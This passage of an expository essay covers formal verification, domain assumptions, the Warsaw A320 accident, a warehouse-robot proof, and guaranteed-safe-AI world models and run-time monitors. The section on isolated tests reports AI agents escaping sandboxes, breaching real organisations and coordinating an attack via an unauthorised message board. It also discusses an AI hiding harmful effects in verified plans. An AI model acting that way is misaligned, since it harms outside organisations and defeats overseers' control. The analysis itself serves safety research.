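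Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, use the name "embedding gap" for the difficulty of connecting proofs about such rescaled numbers with proofs about the quantities they encode. Their example is a car on a straight road 6 m wide, in a changing crosswind. A neural network receives the last two sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line and adjusts its sideways velocity. The wind shifts by at most 1 unit per time step, and each reading is wrong by at most 0.25 m. They divide the proof that the car stays on the road into three statements:

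1. Any controller with a certain property Φ, stated in metres, keeps the car on the road.
2. Any network with a certain property Ξ, stated in rescaled numbers, becomes a controller with property Φ once we add the code that rescales its inputs.
3. This particular network has property Ξ.

Φ requires that if the latest reading x and the previous reading y are both within 3.25 m of the centre line, then |controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25. The number 1.25 comes from the width of the road. Write r for controller(x, y) + 2x − y, e₁ and e₀ for the errors in the latest and previous readings, and w for the next shift in the wind. In the equations for the car's motion, most terms cancel and leave:

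next position = r + w − 2e₁ + e₀

The size of this is less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3 m, which is half the width of the road. The next reading is then within 3.25 m, so the argument applies again at the following step.

The network receives a = (x + 4)/8 and b = (y + 4)/8 instead of x and y. Substituting these into Φ gives Ξ: for all a and b between 0.09375 and 0.90625, |f(a, b) + 16a − 8b − 4| < 1.25. Nothing in this formula shows that it concerns a road. If a supplier changes the rescaling to (x + 5)/10, a reading of 3 m becomes 0.8, which the network handles as if the car were 2.4 m from the centre. Statement 3 is still proved, but statement 2 no longer applies, and the car may leave the road.

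Interactive theorem provers, in which people build proofs with a computer's help, work well for statements like the first, and network verifiers work well for the third, but neither suits the second. Engineers therefore usually write the specification separately for training, for verification and for the proof about the whole system, and judge informally that the versions agree. With the Vehicle language, they write it once, in metres, and a compiler produces all three versions. This removes a source of error, though the compiler can't check the sensor readings against an actual road.

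The gap is wider for language. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that must recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, which matters because some laws require chatbots to disclose that they are not. Software turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and a verifier proves that a network gives the same label to every vector in some region. But most vectors in a region correspond to no sentence, and there is no general way to turn a vector back into words. The paper reports that small regions are easier to verify than large ones but contain few sentences beyond the originals. Building each region around a sentence and its paraphrases gave better results on both counts.

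Paraphrasing introduces new errors. The researchers asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" That is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human, but only someone who understands both sentences can notice the change. If the paraphrase's vector lies inside the verified region, the proof guarantees that the network gives it the wrong label.

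### Specifications that contain a second network

Another way to deal with concepts that resist definition is to learn them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe specifications written in logic whose predicates are neural networks. Suppose g is a network trained on labelled photographs to output a positive number when an image shows a pedestrian, and f is the network that controls a vehicle. For a set Z of images, the requirement could be:

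∀z ∈ Z (g(z) > 0 → f(z) = brake)

The formula is exact, and for small enough networks a verifier can prove or disprove it. A proof shows that f brakes for every image in Z that g classifies as a pedestrian, but not that the vehicle brakes for every pedestrian. If g misses a person in a wheelchair, f may fail to brake without violating the requirement. If g never outputs a positive number, every f satisfies the requirement. If engineers train both networks on the same photographs, f may well miss the same people as g, and the proof won't reveal this.

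The 2026 competition includes problems with this structure. In one, a network generates images of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from each image. The property is that the estimate stays close to the request, so "distance" means whatever the second network outputs. In another, a generator network defines the inputs by producing slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier has to show that a classifier labels all of them correctly. A proof covers the slanted digits this generator can produce, which may not include everyone's handwriting.

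Learned predicates are still useful, because a proof can transfer evidence from one network to another. Suppose tests show that g misses at most 1 in 100 pedestrians, and Z contains every image the vehicle's camera will produce. Since f brakes whenever g detects someone, f also fails to brake for at most 1 in 100. Engineers could test f directly, but with this method each retrained version needs only a new proof, not new photographs. The figure for g still comes from a sample of labelled images, and it applies to the vehicle only if the pedestrians the vehicle meets resemble those in the sample.

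## Assumptions that connect a specification to its environment

To show that pedestrians are safe, a proof about a vehicle's camera network needs further premises about streets and people. In the 1990s Michael Jackson, a software consultant, and Pamela Zave, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, worked out where such premises belong in an argument that a system is correct.

### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

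Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses "the machine" for the programmed computer that engineers build and "the environment" for the part of the world it is supposed to affect. For a lift controller, the environment includes the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. A requirement R is a condition that the customer wants to be true in the environment, for example that the lift comes to a floor when somebody presses the button there. The machine can only switch the motor on and off and read the sensors at each floor. A specification S is a condition on only these events and states, which the machine shares with the environment, so a programmer can satisfy it without knowing anything else about lifts.

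Domain assumptions connect a specification to its environment. In Jackson's elevator example, the sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor switches off. A machine that switches the motor off when the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If a mechanic fits a weaker brake and the car rises 12 inches instead of 8, the same machine stops it almost 4 inches above the floor.

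Let W be the list of domain assumptions. (It does the work that the function W did for input-outcome properties.) The engineers have to prove:

W, S ⊢ R

This means that R can be derived from W and S together. Jackson, who writes E for W, stresses that this is different from adding "if W and S, then R" as a premise. If the engineers forgot to include the 8 inches in W, they could still derive R using that extra premise, but they would be relying on an unstated claim about how far the car coasts. The scheme is meant to put every such claim in W, where somebody can check it.

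Zave says that the environment is the only thing that matters in requirements. What counts as the environment depends on the system being built, so a requirement need not concern the physical world outside the computer. Jackson, for example, counts the rest of the computer and the programs that run on it as the environment for developers of an operating system kernel. The environment of a sorting program could be the program that uses its output. The requirements, R, would then be about lists, and there would be almost no assumptions about the environment in W.

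### A turnstile at a zoo

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, work through a coin-operated turnstile. They start by stating which events their terms stand for, which of these the machine can detect, and who controls them:

| Term | Event | Detectable by the machine | Controlled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | a visitor pushes the barrier to its intermediate position | yes | visitors |
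| Enter | a visitor pushes the barrier fully home and so gets in | no | visitors |
| Coin | someone inserts a valid coin | yes | visitors |
| Lock, Unlock | the turnstile receives a locking or unlocking signal | yes | the machine |

The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. This requirement is not yet a specification, because the machine can't detect entries. Under Jackson and Zave's rules, a specification can mention only events that the machine shares with the environment, constrain only events that the machine controls, and set conditions that depend only on the past.

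Two domain assumptions help turn the requirement into a specification. The first is that pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push. The second is that nobody can push a locked barrier. Jackson and Zave assert the second only while unlocking and locking signals alternate, because they don't know what the mechanism does otherwise. By the first assumption, there are never more entries than pushes, so the machine only has to ensure that there are never more pushes than coins. It can do this by counting both and keeping the barrier locked whenever the counts are equal. It needs a moment to lock the barrier after the push that uses up the last coin, so W must also include a minimum time between pushes.

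A visitor who climbs over the barrier without paying does not violate this requirement, because "Enter" covers only people who push the barrier all the way. If two people squeeze through on one push, the machine counts one push, and the proof is still correct. The zoo's owner would consider both cases failures, but only the table shows that the formula doesn't treat them as violations.

### Designations

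Jackson and Zave call entries like those in the table "designations". A designation gives an informal rule for recognising the observable things that a basic term refers to. In Jackson's example, "x is the mother of y" leaves open whether adoptive mothers count, and "x is the natural mother of y" is unclear in cases of surrogacy. "x is the genetic mother of y" is better, though future genetic engineering could make it unclear too. He accepts that no such rule is perfect and asks only that it be good enough for where and when people will use the system. Conclusions about the system can't be more accurate than the designations, so he recommends using few designations and choosing events that are easy to recognise. For an airline, "flight" is a poor choice, because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly the same one. Take-offs and landings are better,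 and other terms can be defined from them.

A definition adds no claim about the world. For example, a stock controller can define the expected stock of a part as all recorded deliveries minus all recorded withdrawals, and this is a conservative addition. The number of parts on the shelves needs its own designation, because someone can count them. "Expected stock equals actual stock" is then a factual claim, which would be false if someone stole parts.

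Without designations, readers have to guess what the terms mean from the statements that contain them. If a statement seems false, they assume they have misunderstood a term and adjust its meaning until the statement is true. Jackson points out that this makes errors nearly impossible to catch. This is a practical version of the problem Putnam and Lewis discussed, because a document can't be wrong if its words mean whatever makes it true.

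Jackson gives the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant as an example. An indicator on the control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator was showing whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that operated the valve. He thinks the lack of an explicit designation for "valve shut" made this mistake easy. He concludes that in requirements engineering, "without its interpretation a description at any level is literally meaningless".

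### Ground models

In *Why Programming Must Be Supported by Modeling and How?*, Börger calls the requirements, the software specification and the domain assumptions together a "ground model". Experts on the application are responsible for the requirements and the assumptions, and they share responsibility for the specification with the software designers. A ground model should be precise, consistent, complete and correct. Once it is precise, its consistency can be checked mathematically, but its completeness and correctness can't, because they concern the relation between the model and a part of the world that has no sharp boundary and that exists, as an object of study, largely in the experts' heads.

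Börger recommends two other kinds of evidence. The experts and designers go through the model together and compare each element with what it stands for, as people did for a German system that constructs and validates railway timetables. They also run the model in repeated experiments designed to make it fail. Both activities require a language that the experts and designers can all read, so Börger thinks ground models should be written in a disciplined part of natural language. He acknowledges that this contradicts a view widely held among formal methods specialists.

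Edsger Dijkstra, a pioneer of program verification, argued in 1989 that a formal specification could and should separate software from the world. *Engineering and Software Engineering* reports this argument and objects that the developers of a radiotherapy system have to care about how staff identify patients and hold them in position. Dijkstra was right that a programmer can work from S alone, and Jackson agrees. But someone still has to find out whether W is true, because a radiotherapy machine that satisfies S is dangerous if W is false.

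### How far away the robot must start braking

The warehouse robot shows how much a specification can depend on W. The requirement R is still G(moving → d ≥ 0.5). The software can't read the real distance d, only a sensor's estimate of it. The engineer makes three domain assumptions:

- **W1:** The robot travels at 1.0 m/s. After a stop command it continues at that speed for 0.1 s, then brakes evenly and stands still 0.4 s later. If it was travelling more slowly, it needs no more time or distance.
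- **W2:** The sensor's reading is never more than 0.05 m from d.
- **W3:** Nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s.

The specification S is that the software commands a stop as soon as the reading falls to 1.65 m, and lets the robot start only while the reading is above that. The proof that W, S ⊢ R takes four steps:

1. Before the stop command, the reading was above 1.65 m, so by W2 the person was more than 1.60 m away. People and robots don't jump, so d is at least 1.60 m at the moment of the command.
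2. By W1, the robot travels 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 m before it brakes. Its average speed while braking is 0.5 m/s, so it travels another 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 m, or 0.3 m in total.
3. By W3, the person covers at most 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m in the same half second.
4. Even if they approach each other head-on, d is at least 1.60 − 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.5 m until the robot stands still.

Now suppose that Ann runs toward the robot at 3 m/s. In half a second she could cover 1.5 m, leaving a gap of 1.60 − 0.3 − 1.5 = −0.2 m. The gap is negative, so she and the robot collide before it stops. In the worst case this happens about 0.44 s after the stop command, while the robot is still moving at about 0.16 m/s. A perfect sensor would add only 0.05 m to the gap, which is too little to prevent the collision. The proof is still valid, because each step follows from W and S as before, but W3 is false.

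The same calculation gives a trigger distance of 0.85 + 0.5v metres for any assumed top speed v, in metres per second. The distance is 2.35 m for a runner at 3 m/s and 5.85 m for a sprinter at 10 m/s, but a robot that stops whenever anyone comes within 5.85 m may never deliver a shelf. To choose v, the engineer has to find out how people behave in the warehouse. If nothing limits how fast people move, no trigger distance is large enough. A proof of R for a robot that does useful work among people therefore needs some premise about people.

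The engineer has to replace W3, not just add the new observation to W. If W contains both "nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s" and "Ann ran at 3 m/s", it is inconsistent, and R can be derived from it for any trigger distance, including zero. Assigning probabilities to people's speeds, or using a monitor to check the assumptions while the robot runs, can reduce the dependence on one fixed limit.

The other assumptions can also fail. If someone steps out from behind a shelf 1 m away, the sensor may have been reporting a clear aisle until then, which would make W2 false during that time even if the person was walking slowly. Jackson also warns that a new system changes its environment, so W must describe the environment after installation. Workers who learn that the robot always stops may start cutting across in front of it, and measurements taken before it arrived would not include this behavior.

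### An Airbus that had not landed on both legs

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 overran the runway in Warsaw, killing two of the 70 people on board. An aircraft slows down after landing with wheel brakes, spoilers (panels on the wings) and reverse thrust from its engines. Reverse thrust in the air would be catastrophic, so the aircraft prevented it automatically. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the reversers could deploy only if each main landing gear carried at least 6,300 kg, the load needed to compress its shock absorber. The spoilers could deploy under the same condition, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.

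In Jackson's terms, and slightly simplified, the logic for the reversers was:

- **R:** The reversers are available exactly when the aircraft is on the ground.
- **S:** The reversers are available exactly when both shock absorbers are compressed.
- **W:** The aircraft is on the ground exactly when both shock absorbers are compressed.

R follows from S and W in one step. But the crew had heard warnings of sudden changes in the wind and, following the flight manual, approached faster than usual. The right landing gear touched the runway very lightly 770 m from the start, and the left gear touched down 9 seconds later, at 1,525 m. During those 9 seconds, W was false if an aircraft with one gear on the runway counts as being on the ground. Whether it does is a hard case for the designation of "on the ground", and Jackson says no recognition rule fully avoids such cases.

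The spoilers and reversers deployed when the left gear touched down. The wheel brakes, which had a separate condition, took effect about 4 seconds later. The aircraft had used 755 m of the 2,800 m runway between the two touchdowns. It ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 m further on, and caught fire.

O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, an excerpt from a software engineering textbook, says the inquiry showed that the braking software had operated according to its specification. A proof that the software satisfied S would therefore have been correct but would not have prevented the accident. Besides the false assumption, the causes included a strong tailwind and water on the runway. RVS's *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, a page by Peter Ladkin's research group, adds that the official report mentions fundamental causal factors but omits them from its list of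 causes.

### Tests that were supposed to be isolated

Developers who test what an AI agent can do to computer systems usually assume that its actions cannot reach systems outside the test. This assumption failed at two leading AI companies in 2026. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

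OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test that July. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

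Neither case involved a formal proof, so neither was a failure of verification. But a proof that such a test is harmless would need isolation as a premise, and it would have been worthless here because that premise was false. Isolation is also an unusual domain assumption, because Jackson requires a domain assumption to be true "irrespective of the properties and behaviour of the machine". Nothing the robot's software computes makes Ann run, but an agent that is good at breaking into computers may itself make the isolation premise false. Engineers therefore can't leave isolation in W just because it held in past tests with weaker agents. They have to treat it as a requirement on the network and the sandbox, and support it with separate arguments, which will also rest on domain assumptions about hardware and configuration.

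### Systems without a natural specification

All these examples assume that someone can write down S and R. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an article from Galois, a company that sells formal verification, argues that nobody can do this for most systems. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels are exceptions. Their specifications are mathematically simple and easy to reason about, describe what happens at a clear boundary, are widely agreed on, and change little as the system develops. The article conjectures that verifying a system with a good specification is expensive but not difficult. It suggests that no precise and coherent specification is possible for a web browser or a word processor.

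Its main evidence comes from PDF, a document format with a well-maintained standard and many implementations. Users blame the program when a document won't open, so every PDF reader tries to repair faulty documents, and each does it slightly differently. In a large collection, Galois could classify some documents as good and some as malicious, but it had no way to classify most of them. After several years of work on a project funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency, the company had a formal specification that neither matched what real PDF readers do nor captured what they ought to do. Clients also often replied that they had never thought about the situation when asked whether a system should allow some behaviour. The article predicts that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck.

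The PDF case supports a weaker conclusion than the title. A committee could write a precise rule that PDF readers must reject every document that departs from the standard, but users would hate it because many of their documents would no longer open. PDF lacks a specification that is both precise and accepted by its users. In some fields, an authority can impose a precise specification. Aviation regulators, for instance, can refuse to certify an aircraft whatever its users would prefer. Galois also concedes that compilers and microkernels are easy to specify only with today's tools, which took half a century to develop, so other systems may become easy to specify too.

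A safety requirement also doesn't have to describe the whole system. The article's example is the programming language Rust, whose compiler checks that a program will cause no memory errors, whatever else the program does. The robot requirement is partial too, since it doesn't specify which shelf to fetch or which route to take. Partial specifications avoid much of the difficulty with browsers and PDF readers, as long as people can agree on the one thing to rule out.

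Jackson's account helps explain which systems are on Galois' list of exceptions. Engineers design computers so that a formal description of them is reliable. There is no doubt about whether somebody has pressed a key, while it can be unclear whether one car has hit another. A compiler turns one text into another, so its requirement concerns things that already have exact descriptions. The warehouse owner can state a distance almost as exactly, but "person" still needs a designation.

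## World models in guaranteed safe AI

The proof about the warehouse robot needed three domain assumptions. An AI system that balances a power grid or designs medicines would need far more, many of them probabilistic. In guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues propose to put all these assumptions into a world model and prove that the AI is safe relative to that model. The AI's safety in an actual warehouse also depends on how well the model fits that warehouse, and critics of the programme have focused on this.

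### Policy, world model, specification and verifier

The formal definition of a guaranteed safe AI system has four parts:

- The policy π takes everything the AI has observed and done so far, and returns a probability for each action it could take next.
- The world model m takes a state of the world and an action. It returns a set of probability distributions over what the AI observes next and what state the world is in.
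- The specification ψ gives each pair of a policy and a world model a score from 0 to 1.
- The verifier computes or estimates the score ψ(π, m).

A system qualifies if the verifier's answer lies in a range that people have decided to permit.

The world model returns a set of distributions because people can put numbers on some uncertainties but not on others. Economists call the second kind Knightian uncertainty. Suppose someone stands in the robot's path, and the robot can advance or wait. The engineers think that people fail to step aside between 1% and 5% of the time, but they can't be more precise. If ψ is the lowest probability of avoiding a collision across the set, advancing scores 0.95 and waiting scores 1. An owner who demands 0.99 will reject a policy of advancing. If the engineers change the range to between 0.1% and 0.5%, advancing scores 0.995 and passes, although the robot and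 the people are the same.

The four parts do not include the real environment. Someone could satisfy the formal definition with a world model in which people pass through robots unharmed, because the score depends only on π and m. The informal definition in the body of the paper adds that the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. This condition concerns the real environment, so a verifier that receives only π and m can't check it.

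### Two scales

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if engineers succeeded in building it:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the AI's implementation |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature |
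| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

They rank specifications in the same way:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges go by their intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
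| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | Logical formulas whose predicates include neural networks |
| 5 | Formulas that an AI assembles from parts, all of which humans audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalise |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context |

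The robot requirement is at level 3. Higher levels are harder partly because a specification can mention only what the world model represents. If the model represents people as moving points, a specification can forbid the robot to touch them but can't distinguish a bruise from a broken leg. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because the effects of advice depend on many kinds of facts. Engineers can substitute something easier to measure, but an AI that optimises hard for the substitute may satisfy it in ways nobody wanted. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

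### What predicates refer to at level 5

Level 5 seems the most likely to allow a specification without real-world content, because it requires no assumptions about the environment. Its specifications have the form ∀w Φ(w), where w ranges over all possible worlds. But Φ still contains predicates, and someone has to determine what each one refers to in each world.

Suppose Φ is the robot requirement. In some possible worlds, people run too fast for any robot to brake in time, so no robot that drives among people satisfies Φ. A parked robot doesn't satisfy it either, because in some worlds a forklift pushes the robot into someone. The engineer can avoid this by defining "moving" as "the software commands a speed above 0". The parked robot then satisfies the requirement in every world, but the requirement is now about the software's output and allows the forklift accident.

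Properties of a program's inputs, outputs and memory are therefore the natural candidates for level 5. One of the paper's examples of an easy task involves a property close to this kind: nobody can log in to a machine without the correct credentials. Engineers can prove this about the program without describing its surroundings if "correct" means that the password matches a stored one. But a thief with a stolen password would also meet that condition, so proving that the person logging in is the account's owner requires premises about password theft.

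Even the password property holds in all possible worlds only if it is a property of the program as a mathematical object. Some possible worlds contain a computer with a cracked circuit board that lets everyone in. To make any such claim about a physical machine, the engineer has to restrict it to worlds in which the hardware works, and this restriction is a domain assumption. The paper suggests that engineers might model an AI's sensors at level 5. That is plausible for a sensor's digital logic, but "the reading is within 0.05 m of the true distance" is false in any world where enough dirt covers the lens.

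### Physics and initial conditions

At level 4 the assumptions come from physics, which is better supported by evidence than most sciences. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best current theories are probably completely accurate in some domains; nobody expects quantum gravity to affect today's AI systems, for instance. The specification would also have to require the system to stay within those domains.

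In a footnote they acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on what human cells are like, which nobody can deduce from the laws of physics. People have to infer such initial conditions from data. In the warehouse, likewise, the laws of motion imply how far a robot of a given mass slides on a given floor, but not what the floor is made of or where Ann is standing. Physics also has no predicate for "person", so somebody has to specify which arrangements of matter count as people.

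Human behaviour is a problem for any world model that includes people. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" expresses doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both easy to understand and highly accurate, since such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. It suggests listing a set of possible behaviours instead, and requiring the verifier to check the specification for every one of them. The robot proof already used this approach, since it covered every path a person could take under the assumption that nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s.

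### When an abstraction is sound

A level 4 model leaves out most physical detail, so it needs a proof that the omissions are harmless. An abstraction replaces exact states with coarse ones. It is sound if it never excludes anything that can happen. Let X be the set of exact states, and let f take each exact state to what can follow it. Let A be the set of coarse states, let a link each exact state to its coarse descriptions, and let g be the coarse model's version of f. The paper's condition is:

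f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

Each side reads from left to right. On the left, the system takes a step and we then describe the result coarsely. On the right, we describe the starting point coarsely and then let the coarse model take the step. The sign ⪯ means that the right side allows everything the left side does. The paper states this for probability distributions. For plain sets of possible states, in the more usual notation, it becomes:

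for every x in X, a(f(x)) ⊆ g(a(x))

Suppose x is the distance between the robot and a person, and it changes by at most 1 m per time step. The coarse states are "far" (more than 2 m), "near" (0.5 m to 2 m) and "too close" (less than 0.5 m). This coarse model is sound:

| Coarse state now | Possible coarse states after one step |
|---|---|
| far | far, near |
| near | far, near, too close |
| too close | near, too close |

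From x = 2.4 m, for example, the distance after one step is between 1.4 m and 3.4 m. These distances are "near" or "far", and the first row contains both. Since "too close" never follows "far" directly, the robot always has at least one step's warning. The model is an over-approximation, meaning that it also allows transitions that can't happen. The first row, for instance, permits a person 10 m away to be "near" one step later. These extra transitions may lead engineers to reject a safe policy, but not to accept an unsafe one.

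If Ann runs and closes 2 m in one step, she goes from 2.4 m ("far") to 0.4 m ("too close"). The first row excludes this transition, so the model isn't sound for a warehouse with Ann in it.

The f in the condition is also a mathematical object. A proof can show that the table is right if distances change by at most 1 m per step, but it can't show that distances in the warehouse change that slowly. Engineers therefore need measurements as well as a theorem to claim that a model soundly over-approximates the real environment.

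### The probability that the world model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound that takes errors in the world model into account. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the policy satisfies its specification relative to the model for n steps. Then the policy satisfies it in the real world with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

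For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37. For ε = 0.000001, it is about 0.99. If the robot takes one step per second, 10,000 steps last less than three hours. A year of continuous operation is about 31.5 million steps, and a bound of 0.99 over that time requires an ε of about 3 in 10 billion.

The true probability may be much higher than the bound, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident. But ε has to be the chance of an error at the next step given that there has been none so far. If ε is only the average chance of an error per step, then with ε = 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, the errors could be spread so that every run contains exactly one, and the guaranteed probability would be 0.

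The paper offers the bound as a very simple example and assumes a value for ε. Engineers could estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with observed steps. If N steps show no mismatch, and the steps are independent samples of the conditions in which the robot will work, they can be 95% confident that ε is less than about 3/N. Showing that ε is below 0.000001 would therefore take about 3 million steps without a mismatch, or about 35 days at one step per second. Showing that it is below 3 in 10 billion would take roughly 300 years, though testing many robots at once could shorten this.

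This method is a form of testing, and it has the same weakness that the paper finds in tests of autonomous vehicles. A million safe miles may stop being good evidence of safety if human drivers get used to autonomous vehicles and become more aggressive around them. Testing a world model still has an advantage over testing each AI separately, because engineers can use the same model to verify many policies.

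But a new policy may take the robot to places where nobody has measured the model's accuracy. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a delivery agent that trains in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a rarely used shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the training data included none of the forklifts that drive there. Existing methods can measure the error of a learned world model, but Delgrange notes that they often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. He proposes updating these error estimates while the agent works and marking routes like the shortcut as uncertified.

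Someone also has to recognise when the world model doesn't match the world. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, survey AI agents that write programs for robots and conclude that trustworthy evidence about what these programs do is increasingly the limiting factor. They cite a benchmark on which thirteen AI systems judged from images whether a robot had handled an object correctly. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. Systems this unreliable can't establish that a model errs less than once in a million steps.

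### Dickson's objection and over-approximation

In the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs of this kind concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software was free of certain faults, but no proof that the spacecraft would land on Mars. He adds that a proof about the physical world would need detailed and complete data about initial conditions.

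Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, quotes these passages in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and accepts that the guarantees are about a model. She replies that the model can be accurate without being exact. Her example is a model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That prediction can be true even if nobody knows what the temperature will be, and a proof that needs only the upper limit doesn't require complete initial data.

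The reply answers Dickson's demand for complete data, since supporting "below 50" takes much less evidence than supporting a forecast of 41.3. His main point still holds, because "below 50" is a claim about a real temperature, and only thermometers and knowledge of the equipment can support it. Ammann seems to accept this, since she recommends a further safeguard in case the model is wrong.

### Run-time monitors

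A run-time monitor compares sensor readings with what the world model allows. If they disagree, it hands control to a simpler and more cautious backup system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off may be dangerous, for instance in a self-driving car on a motorway. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The engineers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody has proven a limit on the error. A monitor could detect when the real ball's motion departs from the simulation.

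For the warehouse robot, a monitor could check the assumption that nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s. The robot drives at 1.0 m/s, so in 0.2 s the distance can shrink by at most 0.52 m if the assumption is true. Each reading may be off by 0.05 m, so the monitor has to allow a fall of up to 0.62 m between readings 0.2 s apart. If Ann runs toward the robot at 3 m/s, the distance shrinks by 0.8 m in 0.2 s, and the readings show a fall of at least 0.7 m. The monitor therefore always detects her within 0.2 s and commands a stop.

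By then the gap between Ann and the robot has shrunk by 0.8 m, and it shrinks by up to 1.8 m more while the robot stops. To keep half a metre between them, the robot must have detected her at least 3.1 m away. If she runs out from behind a shelf 2 m away, the monitor triggers too late. Someone who walks at 1.8 m/s may not trigger it, because the readings could show the gap shrinking by less than 0.62 m, and the robot might stop only 0.4 m from them. The monitor makes the system safer, but a proof that includes it needs new premises about where and how fast people can appear.

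Engineers can also shorten the period each proof covers. In one design Ammann describes, the verifier shows only that for the next two steps, the system stays in states from which the backup can still bring it to safety. Such proofs are easier to find, but short periods don't improve the bound by themselves. A hundred runs of 100 steps still total 10,000 steps, so with ε = 0.0001 the bound for all of them together is again 0.37. Short runs help if someone checks the model between them and stops the system when the model no longer fits.

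### Hatfield-Dodds's objection and explicit assumptions

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework's proponents haven't solved the safety problem but "just moved it around a bit", because they now have to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

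Ammann replies that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be false. In guaranteed safe AI, people write these beliefs down where others can inspect and dispute them. The 2024 paper argues similarly that if nobody can build a good enough world model for some specification, then presumably no method can ensure that an AI satisfies it. This claim is too strong, because a locked door keeps a robot away from people even if nobody has modeled how the robot plans its route. This still assumes that the lock holds, but that is a much smaller assumption.

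Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved, but moving it can be worthwhile. "This robot is safe" is hard to test directly, but anyone with a stopwatch can test the assumption that people move no faster than 1.6 m/s. For a chatbot, there may be no similarly simple assumption to test. Ammann herself doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. She also thinks it is better suited to power grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics don't dominate, than to problems that depend on what individual people do.

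A capable AI might also find a plan that passes verification but hides a harmful effect that the world model doesn't represent. To prevent this, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the plan is the only solution to the problem. The AI can then either give that one answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. Few practical problems have a unique solution unless someone adds conditions that single one out, so she would also accept a limit on how much the AI can choose.

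### Proofs about physical devices

The most ambitious claims about physical proofs are in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise the proposal, engineers would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a proof from physics that it meets its specification. They would then combine these parts into larger systems, whose proofs would build on those of the parts. The proposal is a response to attackers who have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, so each part would also follow a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Other proposed devices include AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time, and sensors that erase their secret keys if someone tampers with them.

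A physical proof of this kind applies to a real chip only if the chip has the layout and materials the proof describes. Dickson asks how anyone could know this, given that a factory may introduce defects or hidden circuits. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular device, and agrees that people would also need reason to trust that nobody had altered the hardware.

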